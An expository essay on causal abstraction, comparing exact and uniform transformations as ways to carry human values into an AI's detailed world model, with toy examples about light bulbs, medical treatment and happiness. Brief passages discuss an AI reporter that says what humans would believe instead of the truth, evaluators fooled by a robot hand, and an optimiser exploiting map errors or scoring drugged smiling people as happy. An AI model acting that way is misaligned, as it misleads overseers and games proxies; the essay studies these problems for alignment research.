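# Uniform and distribution-relative causal abstraction when an AI creates unprecedented states

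## What is a causal abstraction, and how could it carry human values into an AI's model?

A causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarse causal model of the same system. It holds when both models give matching predictions about the effects of actions. Physicists use one when they discuss the temperature of a gas instead of the motions of its molecules, and political scientists use one when they discuss blocs of voters instead of single ballots. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) trace the mathematical version of the idea to work of the past decade and list causal inference and the interpretation of neural networks among its uses.

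Causal abstraction is relevant to AI safety because people and AIs may describe the world at different levels of detail. People state their values in coarse terms, such as a patient's health or whether a diamond is still in its vault. A capable AI may plan with a much finer model in which no variable stands for "health". An abstraction from the AI's model to the human one would translate each fine-grained state into a human description, to which people's values already apply. This use of an abstraction is called value transfer. However, definitions of abstraction differ on the range of background conditions over which the two models must match, and an AI's actions may produce conditions that no person has encountered.

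### Where the problem came from

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, gave an early account of this difficulty for a single agent that changes its model of the world. The agent's goal refers to the states of its ontology, the model it uses to predict its surroundings. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer among the basic objects. The goal then refers to things the new model may not contain, and the agent cannot plan until someone repairs the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

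One option is to define the goal over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and an input signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He proposed building a function from the new model's states to the old model's states and applying the old goal to the function's output.

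Ten years later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed a version of the problem in which the coarse model belongs to a person and the fine one to an AI. Their research group, ARC, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between the two models. This is harder than de Blanc's case in one respect, because nobody has written down the model in a person's head, whereas his programmers wrote the original ontology and could read it.

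### A room with two bulbs

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with an equation for each variable that the model explains. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a small one. A room has two light bulbs and a window. The variables B1 and B2 record whether each bulb burns (1 for yes, 0 for no), and L records whether the room is light. These three are endogenous variables, since the model's equations determine their values. Three more, E1, E2 and E3, are exogenous: their values come from outside the model. The equations are

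B1 = E1, B2 = E2, L = B1 or B2 or E3,

so E3 stands for daylight through the window.

A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables, and this room has eight possible contexts. Given a context, the equations determine every other variable, so a probability distribution over contexts captures all the model's uncertainty. Rubenstein and colleagues set E1, E2 and E3 by three fair coin flips, so each context has probability 1/8.

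An intervention sets chosen endogenous variables to particular values, overriding their equations. Removing the first bulb sets B1 to 0 regardless of E1 and leaves the equation for L unchanged. In the example, nobody can reach the light switch and the window has no curtains, so people can do only four things: nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. When a theorist compares two models, they must agree only for the allowed interventions.

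A person who thinks only of "the lamps" and "the light" has a model with two endogenous variables. Its equations are Lamps = F1 and Light = Lamps or F2, where F1 and F2 are exogenous and F2 is again daylight. This is the high-level model, and the model with separate bulbs is the low-level one. The abstraction map, τ, sends each low-level state to a high-level state. It counts the lamps as on if at least one bulb is on, and leaves the light unchanged. The intervention map, ω, sends low-level actions to high-level ones. Removing both bulbs maps to "turn the lamps off", and doing nothing maps to doing nothing.

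With the fair coins, removing just one bulb leaves the lamps on half the time. No action in the coarse model has that effect, so for now we have to exclude it from the allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the same problem in an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. A coarse model that tracks the vote totals of three groups works well for decisions about which advertisements to run, but it has no clear counterpart for forcing one particular voter's ballot.

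The map τ also turns a probability distribution over low-level states into one over high-level states, called the pushforward. The pushforward gives each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states that τ sends to it. At least one bulb is lit in six of the eight contexts, so "lamps on" has a probability of 3/4.

### Two routes to the same prediction

Beckers and Halpern explain the central requirement by comparing two ways to predict the high-level effects of a low-level intervention. The first is to carry out the intervention in the detailed model, work out the probabilities of the detailed outcomes, and push them forward through τ. The second is to translate the intervention with ω, apply the result in the coarse model, and read off the probabilities there. The models agree about an intervention when both methods give the same distribution.

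In the room they do. Let the coarse model have its lamps on with probability 3/4 and daylight, independently, with probability 1/2. Either route then gives these figures:

| High-level state | Do nothing | Remove both bulbs |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps off, room dark | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Lamps off, room light | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Lamps on, room light | 3/4 | 0 |

Rubenstein and colleagues use a gas as an example. To predict how heating changes its temperature and pressure, a physicist could alter the motion of every molecule and then compute the two quantities from the result. If reasoning directly about temperature and pressure gives the same answer, the physicist can ignore the molecules.

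Their example of failure is cholesterol. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total combines two substances, one harmful to the heart and one protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so no single prediction based on the total can match both. Total cholesterol is the wrong variable for predicting heart disease, but as *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online distillation of the paper, points out, it would be a good variable for a disease that depended on the total alone.

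Lorenz and Tull treat agreement between the routes as the fundamental rule of abstraction, common to its many current definitions. They also report that there is no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

### Carrying a utility through the map

Suppose the person in the room wants to read and pays for the electricity. A utility function u over high-level states might award 1 point for a light room and deduct 0.2 when the lamps are on. The AI's model contains no "lamps", but τ closes the gap. For any low-level state v, define

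U(v) = u(τ(v)).

A state with one bulb burning and one dead maps to "lamps on, room light" and scores 0.8. A state with no bulb burning and the sun shining scores 1. Doing nothing scores an average of 7/8 − 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.725 over contexts, and removing both bulbs scores an average of 0.5. An AI that maximised U would leave the bulbs alone, although nobody gave it a preference about individual bulbs.

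This is de Blanc's construction in causal terms. He allowed the map to be uncertain, so that a detailed state can correspond to several coarse states with different probabilities. For that case, the Alignment Forum post *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* defines utility as an expectation, so the AI scores each of its own world-histories by the average human utility of the histories it might correspond to.

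An abstraction can be used to evaluate outcomes, to identify what a human word refers to, and to let people approve plans. Discussions of value transfer often fail to distinguish these uses, even though they place different demands on the two routes.

### Evaluating outcomes

To evaluate a plan, the AI predicts the result with its own model, applies τ, and then applies u. This uses only the act-then-abstract route, so the human model's equations don't affect the evaluation. If the reader wrongly believed that someone had painted over the window, they would predict darkness after both bulbs were removed, but U would still give 1 point whenever the sun lit the room.

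In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model human value in much this way. They treat a person's ontology as a function that takes a whole course of events and returns the strength of each feature the person cares about. The value of the events is the sum of those strengths, each weighted by how much the person likes the feature. The person may be unable to compute this function. For example, someone can care whether a long mathematical proof is correct without being able to check it.

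Evaluating a plan requires τ to describe correctly every state the plan might reach. This is difficult when the AI is searching for high scores, because the search selects for errors in τ, so they don't average out. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* argues that the map must therefore be very powerful and reliable. If it maps even one terrible history to a human description that looks good, a planner searching for the best description may pursue that history.

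### Picking out what a word refers to

So far τ has been given. In practice someone has to find it, and the detailed model's variables are unlabeled. Christiano and colleagues expect each human concept to be some function of the AI's variables. A person's model may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "out of the country", while the AI's model has a variable for the contents of every point in space. The function finds the diamond among those points and returns the human category for its location. That function is easy to state because the example specifies both models.

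Otherwise, a natural way to find τ is to ask which low-level pattern plays the causal role that the human model gives to the word. For example, "the lamps are on" could mean that at least one bulb burns or that both do. With the fair coins, if it means both, the lamps are off while the room is light 5/8 of the time. In the human equation, only daylight can explain that, so daylight must be present at least 5/8 of the time. But with both bulbs removed, the room is light only half the time. Of the two readings, only the at-least-one reading can make the routes agree.

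The verdict also depends on the distribution. If one switch feeds both bulbs and neither ever fails, then E1 always equals E2, and the two readings give identical results both when people do nothing and when they remove both bulbs. Agreement on those cases therefore can't settle which pattern the word picks out. Picking out the pattern requires contexts or interventions varied enough to make the two readings give different results, although evaluation with a known τ doesn't require this.

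De Blanc ran an experiment of this kind. His agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that would let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The translated goal was to stand on the rightmost square, which is surely the right translation. The result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the two models shared their actions and sensor readings, which limit how their states can be matched. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

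*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a suitable function τ must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, split the same observations into the same parts but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when hers accounts for all the interaction between the parts and is also redundant (roughly, either part alone is enough to reveal it). If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this is a condition for τ to exist for the concept her variable represents. The agents' models in this result encode probability distributions over observations, so the guarantee does not by itself cover what happens once an action changes those distributions. Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful about the general case. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction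 connects the two models.

### Letting people approve plans

Approval uses the abstract-then-act route. People hear a plan in their own terms, predict its results with their own model, and accept it if they like those results. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* describes an AI that plans this way on a person's behalf. Such an AI searches for plans better than the person can, but it uses the person's predictions instead of its own better ones. It could find the solution to a logic puzzle that the person can check but could never have found. But it would foresee almost nothing about a plan that relies on nanotechnology, because the human model assigns the nanotechnology no effects.

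When the routes agree about a plan, approval and evaluation coincide, because the average of u(τ(v)) over the AI's predicted outcomes equals the average of u over the outcomes the person predicts. Both parties in the room would get 0.725 and 0.5. When the routes disagree, people approve plans for results that will not happen. Approval therefore requires both a correct τ and human equations that are right about the proposed plan.

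It also requires people to know the facts. Lang and Forré distinguish the features present in a course of events from those an observer believes are present. They recall an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand for merely being in front of the ball. Having the AI report the facts may not solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues warn that training may produce either of two reporters: one that translates the AI's own model of the world into human terms, or one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers as long as the people checking them make no mistakes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest reporter,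 even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still produce an honest reporter, but people cannot infer honesty from a record of approved answers.

### Which contexts count?

Suppose again that one switch feeds both bulbs and that neither has ever failed. A person in that room may reasonably think that removing one bulb, the awkward action from earlier, makes no difference to the lamps. If ω maps that removal to "do nothing", the routes agree for all four interventions. The person's model is coarse, but nobody in the room could have noticed an error in it.

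Then the second bulb burns out. Removing the first bulb at night now leaves the room dark, but the lamps are still on in the human model, so a person who must approve the removal would see no reason to object. τ still describes the dark room correctly, so U correctly scores it at zero. An AI that took "lamps on" to mean that both bulbs are lit would be wrong even before the removal, because it would count the lamps as off while one bulb still lit the room.

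When the bulb fails, the equations of both models stay the same and only the probabilities of the contexts change. Must the two routes agree only under the distribution over contexts that fits human experience so far, under every possible distribution, or under some range in between?

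## What does an abstraction that holds for one distribution guarantee?

The least demanding of these options requires agreement under a single distribution over contexts. Rubenstein and colleagues defined this kind of abstraction and called it an exact transformation. "Exact" means that the probabilities from the two routes must match exactly under that distribution, though they need not match under others.

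Write Pr_L for the chosen distribution over low-level contexts and Pr_H for the one over high-level contexts. For an allowed intervention i, Pr_L^i is the distribution over low-level states after someone carries out i. Pr_H^ω(i) is the corresponding distribution in the high-level model after the translated intervention ω(i). The high-level model with Pr_H is an exact transformation of the low-level model with Pr_L if

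τ(Pr_L^i) = Pr_H^ω(i) for every allowed intervention i.

The left side is the result of acting and then abstracting, and the right side reverses that order. The room with fair-coin bulbs passes this test for its two allowed interventions, doing nothing and removing both bulbs.

The equation must hold for every intervention i, but only for one distribution Pr_L. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) separates a model's variables and equations from its "environment", the distribution over contexts. It points out that exact transformations assume a fixed environment without addressing how the abstraction depends on it. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, which reviews the later work of Beckers and Halpern, John Wentworth calls the definition of exact transformations the obvious starting point for defining abstraction as broadly as possible.

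### Conditions on the intervention map

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to be surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. In the room, people can remove bulbs but can't force a bulb to burn. Surjectivity therefore excludes a coarse model that allows "switch the lamps on", because nobody could carry out that action. If people can physically carry out every low-level intervention, they can also carry out every high-level one, so a person choosing among plans in the coarse model will never pick an impossible plan. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) points out that the condition also rules out other useful relations between models, such as the inclusion of a small model in a larger one.

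The other condition is that ω preserves the order of interventions. One intervention comes before another if the later one sets all the same variables to the same values, possibly along with others. Removing the first bulb comes before removing both, because someone can remove the first and then the second without undoing anything. If one intervention comes before another, its translation must also come before the other's translation.

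Without this condition, the equation can hold for an absurd translation. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example with two quantities that always cancel. For instance, a gambler might place a bet and an equal bet on the other side, so that the net winnings are always zero. Voiding the second bet makes the net winnings vary with the first, and voiding both makes them zero again. A coarse model could have one variable for the net winnings, which varies as the first bet does, and another for the gambler's bank balance. If ω translates both "do nothing" and "void both" as "set the net winnings to zero", and "void the second bet" as "do nothing", all the probabilities match. But the coarse model then represents leaving the bets alone as an intervention and voiding the second bet as doing nothing.

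Requiring "do nothing" to translate to "do nothing" would fix that case but not a related one. Suppose the first bet always pays 1 and the second varies. Voiding the second bet then amounts to setting the net winnings to 1, and voiding both amounts to setting them to 0. In the detailed model, the gambler can void the second bet today and the first tomorrow, but in the coarse model the second step contradicts the first, since the net winnings can't be set to both 1 and 0. Someone who approves a plan one step at a time would run into this contradiction halfway through.

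Lorenz and Tull drop the order-preservation requirement from their definition of exact transformation. The guarantee about expected utility derived below still holds, because its proof uses only the equation.

### What the definition was for

Rubenstein and colleagues wanted a test for whether a detailed model and a coarser one can both count as causal descriptions of the same system. If the coarser model passes, its variables count as causes in their own right, and a claim such as "raising the temperature increases the pressure" is meaningful.

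They applied the test to three common ways of simplifying a model: leaving variables out, replacing many small variables with their averages, and describing only the state a changing system settles into. Averaging works in a linear model if every small cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. They proved that all three methods can give exact transformations, and that a chain of exact transformations is itself exact, so a modeller can simplify in stages.

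Those proofs hold for any distribution over contexts. The examples that motivated the definition therefore meet a stronger condition than it requires. Rubenstein and colleagues warned that their results depend on the set of allowed interventions and would fail for a larger set, but they gave no similar warning about the distribution.

### Equal expected utilities

Suppose a person's utility function u scores high-level states, and the AI scores each low-level state v by U(v) = u(τ(v)), as before. The expected utility of an allowed intervention i in the AI's model is the sum, over all low-level states v, of

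Pr_L^i(v) × u(τ(v)).

Now group the low-level states by the high-level state h to which τ sends them. Every state in a group has the same utility, u(h), and the total probability of the group is by definition τ(Pr_L^i)(h). The expected utility is therefore the sum, over all high-level states h, of

τ(Pr_L^i)(h) × u(h).

In an exact transformation, τ(Pr_L^i) equals Pr_H^ω(i), so the expected utility of i under τ(Pr_L^i) equals the expected utility of ω(i) in the human model. This holds for every allowed intervention, so the two models rank the interventions in the same order.

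The guarantee holds for every u, so people can change what they value without checking the abstraction again. It also covers attitudes to risk, because the whole distribution over high-level states matches, not only its average. If two detailed interventions translate to the same human action, they have equal expected utility, so the person has no reason to care which one the AI chooses. Because ω is surjective, the person's favourite action always has at least one implementation, and every implementation of it is among the best options in the AI's model. The guarantee holds even if nobody has seen the resulting states before. For example, if removing both bulbs is an allowed intervention, it covers the dark room even if nobody has ever removed a bulb.

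However, the AI must take its utilities from the human model through τ. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) studied agents that repeatedly choose among interventions in a detailed model and a coarse one, each with its own reward variable. They proved that even under an exact abstraction, the best action in the detailed model can translate to an inferior action in the coarse one. This can happen even if the abstraction keeps the outcomes in the right order. Suppose one action always has a fair outcome, and another has a good or a bad outcome with equal probability. If the AI scores bad, fair and good as 0, 6 and 10, it prefers the first action by 6 to 5. If a person scores them as 0, 4 and 10, the person prefers the second by 5 to 4. Their preferences differ even though the probabilities match exactly. Defining U as u(τ(v)) removes this problem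 because it leaves only one set of scores.

Small mismatches in probability need not change which action is chosen. Zennaro and colleagues show that the expected rewards of an action and its translation differ by at most the sum of two errors: the abstraction error, which is the distance between the results of the two routes, and the distortion that the map introduces into the rewards. The best action stays best if this sum is at most half the gap in expected reward between it and the runner-up, because the best action's expected reward can then fall by at most half the gap and the runner-up's can rise by at most half.

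In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use a similar bound to choose which community to lock down during a simulated epidemic. Their algorithm tries the options in a coarse simulator that needs less compute, discards those that score too far below the best, and tests the rest in a detailed simulator. With a small enough cut-off, it came closer to the best achievable results than a standard search of the detailed simulator alone. They caution that the theoretical guarantee depends on the size of the errors, which may be unknown. Both papers also assume one fixed distribution over contexts for each model.

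### A treatment that appears to do nothing

Suppose half the patients in a population are type A, who recover only if a doctor treats them, and half are type B, who recover only if nobody does. The AI's model has two independent exogenous variables, the patient's type and whether the patient would ordinarily receive treatment. Its endogenous variables are treatment and recovery.

The human model has the same two endogenous variables, but in it recovery is a fair coin flip that does not depend on treatment. The allowed interventions are to do nothing, to treat, and to withhold treatment. Because both models use the same variables and interventions, τ and ω can both be identity maps, which makes ω surjective and order-preserving.

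In the AI's model, only the type A patients recover under "treat", and only the type B patients recover under "do not treat". Each type makes up half of the patients, so half recover in either case. If nobody intervenes, some patients receive treatment and some don't, but each group contains equal numbers of both types, so half of each group recovers. The human model gives the same probabilities in all three cases, so the equation holds and the human model is an exact transformation of the AI's model. Yet treatment determines whether each patient recovers in the AI's model and has no effect on any patient in the human model.

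No experiment on this population with the allowed interventions could reveal the difference. The coin-flip model would fit the results of even a perfect randomised trial on a million patients.

Now let the share of type A patients rise to 90%.

| Probability of recovery | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's model, half type A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI's model, 90% type A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Human model, coin with bias p | p | p |

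No high-level distribution fits both figures if the person keeps the equations of the human model. Changing the distribution of its contexts here means biasing the coin, and the coin has the same bias whether or not the doctor treats the patient. To fit both figures, p would have to be both 0.9 and 0.1. This is because no coin result behaves like a type A patient both with and without treatment.

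The error reverses the person's decision. Suppose recovery is worth 1 and treatment reduces utility by 0.1. With equal numbers of each type, both models give an expected utility of 0.4 for treating and 0.5 for not treating, so not treating is better. With 90% type A, the AI's model gives 0.8 for treating and 0.1 for not treating. The human model gives p − 0.1 and p, so not treating looks better whatever the coin's bias. A person who relied on the human model would veto a treatment that helps 80 more patients in every hundred recover.

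The models stop matching as soon as the share of type A patients moves away from 50%, but the preferred action changes only when that share passes 55%. At that point, each prediction of the fair-coin model is off by 0.05, half the original 0.1 gap between the two options. How much a shift matters for decisions therefore depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities.

Only the proportions of the two types of patient changed. Both types were common from the start, each patient responds to treatment as before, and τ still describes every outcome correctly. An AI that evaluates outcomes with U would still choose the right treatment, but a person asked to approve it would refuse.

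### When patients choose for themselves

The guarantee can also fail when the two types remain equally common. Suppose patients come to sense which type they are, and type A patients seek treatment while type B patients avoid it. If nobody intervenes, everyone recovers. If doctors treat everyone or treat no one, half the patients recover. The coin-flip model gives the same recovery rate in all three cases, so again no choice of p fits. The distribution over contexts changed because a patient's type became correlated with the treatment the patient would ordinarily receive.

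*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) uses a very similar example. In a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Either the drug does nothing, or it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. Mueller and Pearl accept that a policy maker may treat these possibilities as equivalent, because the average effect is zero in both. But if the drug also relieves pain, patients with mild pain would gladly take a drug that does nothing else, but might refuse one that could kill them. A survey of patients who chose for themselves could distinguish the two possibilities. If all of them survived, the drug must affect some people, because otherwise about 10% would have died whatever they chose.

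*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) rejects this approach and argues that, to decide on treatment, a doctor needs only to know the chance of recovery with and without it among patients with the same observed characteristics. This is the best case for accepting an exact transformation, which preserves just those probabilities. The argument is right if the next patient comes from the same population and the doctor knows nothing further about them. A doctor who used the coin-flip model would then decide as well as one who knew about the two types.

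But the argument depends on both conditions. In another of Mueller and Pearl's invented examples, 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. These figures would arise if the drug saved 28% of men and harmed none. Mueller and Pearl combine the trial with a survey of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and work out that it actually saves 49% and kills 21%. If doctors found a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, they could withhold it from them and raise survival to 70%. If the drug harmed no one, looking for such a marker would waste money. The value of giving the drug to every man, or to none, is the same under both explanations, but the value of finding out more is different.

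An AI with a detailed model is likely to learn more about individual patients. Once it learns that a patient is type A, its distribution over contexts for that patient puts no weight on type B, and the guarantee for the half-and-half population no longer applies. A plan to test every patient and treat only type A would cure everyone. In the coin-flip model, the same plan cures half the patients and wastes the cost of the tests.

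No trial can expose the coin-flip model because of a general limit on causal inference. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a hierarchy of causal questions with three levels: seeing (what people observe), doing (what happens if someone acts) and imagining (what would have happened to the same individual if someone had acted differently). Answers at a lower level do not in general determine answers at a higher one. A patient's type is what would happen to that patient under each option, so it belongs to the level of imagining. An exact transformation matches probabilities only at the levels of seeing and doing. Rubenstein and colleagues did not discuss counterfactual reasoning, and left the conditions for preserving it to future work.

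### Two unrelated models

Both models in the treatment example describe the same patients, but Beckers and Halpern show that the definition does not require this. Their construction starts with any two causal models and assigns probability 1 to one context in each. The only allowed intervention is to do nothing, so each model has exactly one possible state. If τ maps every state of the first model to the one possible state of the second, and a similar map goes in the other direction, then each model is an exact transformation of the other.

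For instance, suppose the first model is the room with both bulbs on, and the second is an election in which a proposition passes by 60 votes to 39. The map between states sends every state of the room, lit or dark, to that election result. Pushing the room's distribution forward therefore gives a 60–39 win a probability of 1, as in the election model. Each model allows only one intervention, which does nothing, so the map between interventions, ω, is trivially surjective and order-preserving.

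The guarantee about expected utility still holds, but only trivially. A person who wants the proposition to pass can transfer that value to the room, where every state receives the same score and there is only one action to rank. The example is a bigger problem for finding out what a human word refers to, because "the proposition passed" could refer to a pair of light bulbs if matching probabilities were the only test.

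Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to the parts of the high-level model that the equation does not constrain. If no allowed intervention gives a high-level state positive probability, the contexts that lead to that state can behave in any way without affecting the match. The high-level model is less constrained when fewer interventions are allowed and fewer contexts have positive probability. The room with one switch and two reliable bulbs has this weakness, because the contexts in which only one bulb works have probability zero.

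In the treatment example, both types of patient had a probability of one half, and every combination of treatment and recovery occurred. The human model was wrong about every patient's response to treatment, but the errors for type A patients cancelled the errors for type B patients. Giving every context some weight would therefore not rule out misleading abstractions. Errors can go undetected in contexts that never occur, but also in common contexts whose proportions make the errors cancel.

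This matters when learning an abstraction from data. Felekis and colleagues report that earlier learning methods implicitly assume a fixed environment, so they look for a map that works under the distribution that produced the data. If such a method received records from the half-and-half population, it would find no error in the coin-flip model, and more records from the same population would not reveal one.

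## What changes when the abstraction must hold for every distribution?

The coin-flip model of the treatment passed because the two types of patient happened to be equally common. Beckers and Halpern closed this loophole by requiring a match for every distribution over low-level contexts. They call such an abstraction a uniform transformation. The maps τ and ω stay fixed, and ω must be surjective and order-preserving, as before. The high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level model if

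for every Pr_L there is a Pr_H such that, for every allowed intervention i, τ(Pr_L^i) = Pr_H^ω(i).

Pr_H comes after Pr_L in the definition, so it may depend on Pr_L. In the room with two bulbs, the lamps are on with probability 3/4 if each bulb works half the time, and with probability 0.99 if each works 90% of the time. No single Pr_H fits both cases, so a definition that required the same Pr_H for every Pr_L would exclude even this harmless abstraction.

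But Pr_H comes before i, so it cannot depend on the intervention. If it could, the coin-flip model would pass for any mix of patients. For example, if 90% of patients are type A, a person could predict the result of treating with a coin of bias 0.9 and the result of withholding treatment with a coin of bias 0.1.

A uniform transformation lets the person's probabilities change but keeps their equations fixed. People in the room may have to revise how likely the lamps are to be on, but never how the lamps affect the light.

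### Checking one context at a time

Checking every distribution sounds like an endless task, but Beckers and Halpern prove that it reduces to finding a context map. This is a function τ_U that sends each low-level context to a high-level context that behaves the same way under every allowed intervention. Write M_L(u, i) for the state of the low-level model in context u after someone carries out i, and similarly for M_H. Then τ_U must satisfy

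τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

The room has such a map, which sets F1 to "E1 or E2" and F2 to E3. If people do nothing, the lamps are on in both models exactly when at least one bulb works. If they remove both bulbs, the room is light in both models exactly when there is daylight.

To derive a context map from uniformity, let Pr_L give probability 1 to an arbitrary low-level context u. The equations are deterministic, so after intervention i the low-level model is in one state with probability 1, and τ maps that state to a high-level state h_i. By uniformity, some Pr_H matches this Pr_L for every allowed intervention. Under that Pr_H, the high-level contexts that produce h_i after ω(i) have total probability 1.

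For each intervention, this gives a set of high-level contexts that has probability 1. If there are countably many interventions, the contexts missing from at least one set together have probability zero, so some high-level context belongs to every set. We can choose one such context as τ_U(u), and doing this for every u defines the whole map.

For the converse, suppose that τ_U exists and take any Pr_L. Let Pr_H be its pushforward through τ_U. The probability that the high-level model reaches a state h after ω(i) is then the total probability, under Pr_L, of the low-level contexts u for which M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) = h. By the equation for τ_U, these are exactly the contexts for which τ(M_L(u, i)) = h, so h has the same probability when we apply i to the low-level model and then map the result through τ.

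Beckers and Halpern assume countably many interventions in the proposition that supplies τ_U. They omit this assumption from the next theorem, although the theorem's proof relies on the proposition. Without the assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose a person believes that an alarm rings if someone turns a dial to one exact secret number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly at random. In the AI's model, the alarm never rings. The allowed interventions turn the dial to any real number in the range. For each setting, the alarm rings with probability zero in both models, so the models match under every allowed intervention. But whatever the secret number is, some setting would ring the alarm, so no high-level context behaves as the AI's model does. Real controllers have finitely many settings, so the assumption excludes little in practice.

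The low-level distributions that have a high-level match form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of them also has a match. If Pr_H matches Pr_L and Pr_H′ matches Pr_L′, then mixing Pr_H with Pr_H′ in the same proportions as Pr_L with Pr_L′ gives another matching pair, because interventions and τ act on each part of a mixture separately. With finitely many contexts, every distribution is a mixture of distributions that each give one context probability 1, so if each of those has a match, every distribution does.

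Felekis and colleagues accept that uniform transformations are the stronger notion in theory but consider them infeasible to learn, because a learner would need data from an unlimited number of environments. Being able to run the AI's model from any chosen context partly answers this objection, since it takes only one run for each pair of context and intervention. The room example requires 16 runs. But a model with 100 binary exogenous variables has about 10^30 contexts, so for a large model only a proof could cover them all.

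If a context map exists, the guarantee about expected utility holds for every distribution, provided that the person updates their own probabilities through τ_U. Suppose each bulb in the room works 90% of the time. Doing nothing is then worth 0.797 in the AI's model, but a person who still thinks the lamps are on with probability 3/4 will calculate 0.725. Once the AI tells them the probability is now 0.99, which their model can express, they will also calculate 0.797.

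The room with one switch and two reliable bulbs, where people may also remove just the first bulb, is different. In the context where only the first bulb works, the lamps are on if nobody acts and off if someone removes that bulb. Both actions translate to "do nothing", so a matching high-level context would need its lamps to be both on and off. No context map therefore exists, and revising the person's probabilities cannot change that.

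### Patients who respond differently

The coin-flip model has no context map either, since no result of the coin matches a type A patient both with and without treatment.

The earlier match held for only a narrow set of distributions. The AI's model has four contexts, because a patient of either type may or may not ordinarily receive treatment, so a distribution over them has three free proportions. A match exists only if the two types are equally common and a patient's type is independent of the treatment they would ordinarily receive. The distributions that meet both conditions form a line segment within the three-dimensional convex set of all distributions, and only the share of patients who ordinarily receive treatment varies along it. Almost any change in the population therefore breaks the match.

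A small change would repair the human model. The coin would be replaced with an exogenous variable that records whether treatment helps or harms the patient, and recovery would depend on that variable and on treatment. Type A then maps to "helped" and type B to "harmed". The person still observes only treatment and recovery, but now distinguishes between hidden causes that the coin combined.

A uniform transformation also preserves answers about what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, because one high-level context matches the patient under every allowed intervention. Lorenz and Tull, building on Xia and Bareinboim, define a counterfactual abstraction, which requires agreement about the joint outcomes of several interventions, but only for one distribution. The coin-flip model fails this requirement because half of the patients in the AI's model would recover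 with treatment but not without it, while none would in the human model.

If there are finitely many contexts, all with positive probability, then agreement on all joint outcomes of the allowed interventions is as strong as uniformity. Each low-level context produces a list of outcomes, one for each intervention. That list has positive probability in the low-level model, so it must also have positive probability in the high-level model. Some high-level context must therefore produce it, and that context can serve as τ_U(u). The two requirements differ only over contexts with probability zero.

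### What does "happiness" refer to?

Contexts with probability zero matter when someone has to work out what a human word refers to. Suppose the AI's model has three yes-or-no variables: wellbeing (W), smiling (S) and cooperation (C). Wellbeing causes the other two:

W = E1, C = W, and S = W if E2 = 0, but S = 1 − W if E2 = 1.

E2 records whether something other than wellbeing, such as a drug, controls people's faces. In every past context E2 was 0, so wellbeing and smiling always coincided. The human model has two variables, happiness (H) and cooperation (C), with H = F1 and C = H. People in this example only watch, so the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. We also assume that everyone already agrees on what "cooperation" refers to.

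Does H refer to W or to S?

| Context | W | S | C | Human state if H means W | Human state if H means S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 = 0, E2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unhappy, uncooperative | unhappy, uncooperative |
| E1 = 1, E2 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | happy, cooperative | happy, cooperative |
| E1 = 0, E2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unhappy, uncooperative | happy, uncooperative |
| E1 = 1, E2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | happy, cooperative | unhappy, cooperative |

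Only the first two rows occur under the past distribution, and both readings give an exact transformation there. In the last two rows, the smiling reading describes someone as happy and uncooperative or unhappy and cooperative. The human equation C = H never produces either combination, so the smiling reading has no context map. The wellbeing reading has one, which sets F1 to E1. Requiring uniformity therefore selects the wellbeing reading, even though wellbeing and smiling have always matched in the past. An AI that used the smiling reading would score a drugged, smiling and miserable population as happy.

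This result depends on a person's belief that happiness causes cooperation. If cooperation is removed from the human model, H becomes a single variable with no effects, and both readings pass uniformly. Reading H as "the traffic light outside is green" would also pass, because any yes-or-no variable in the AI's model can match an isolated H when people only watch.

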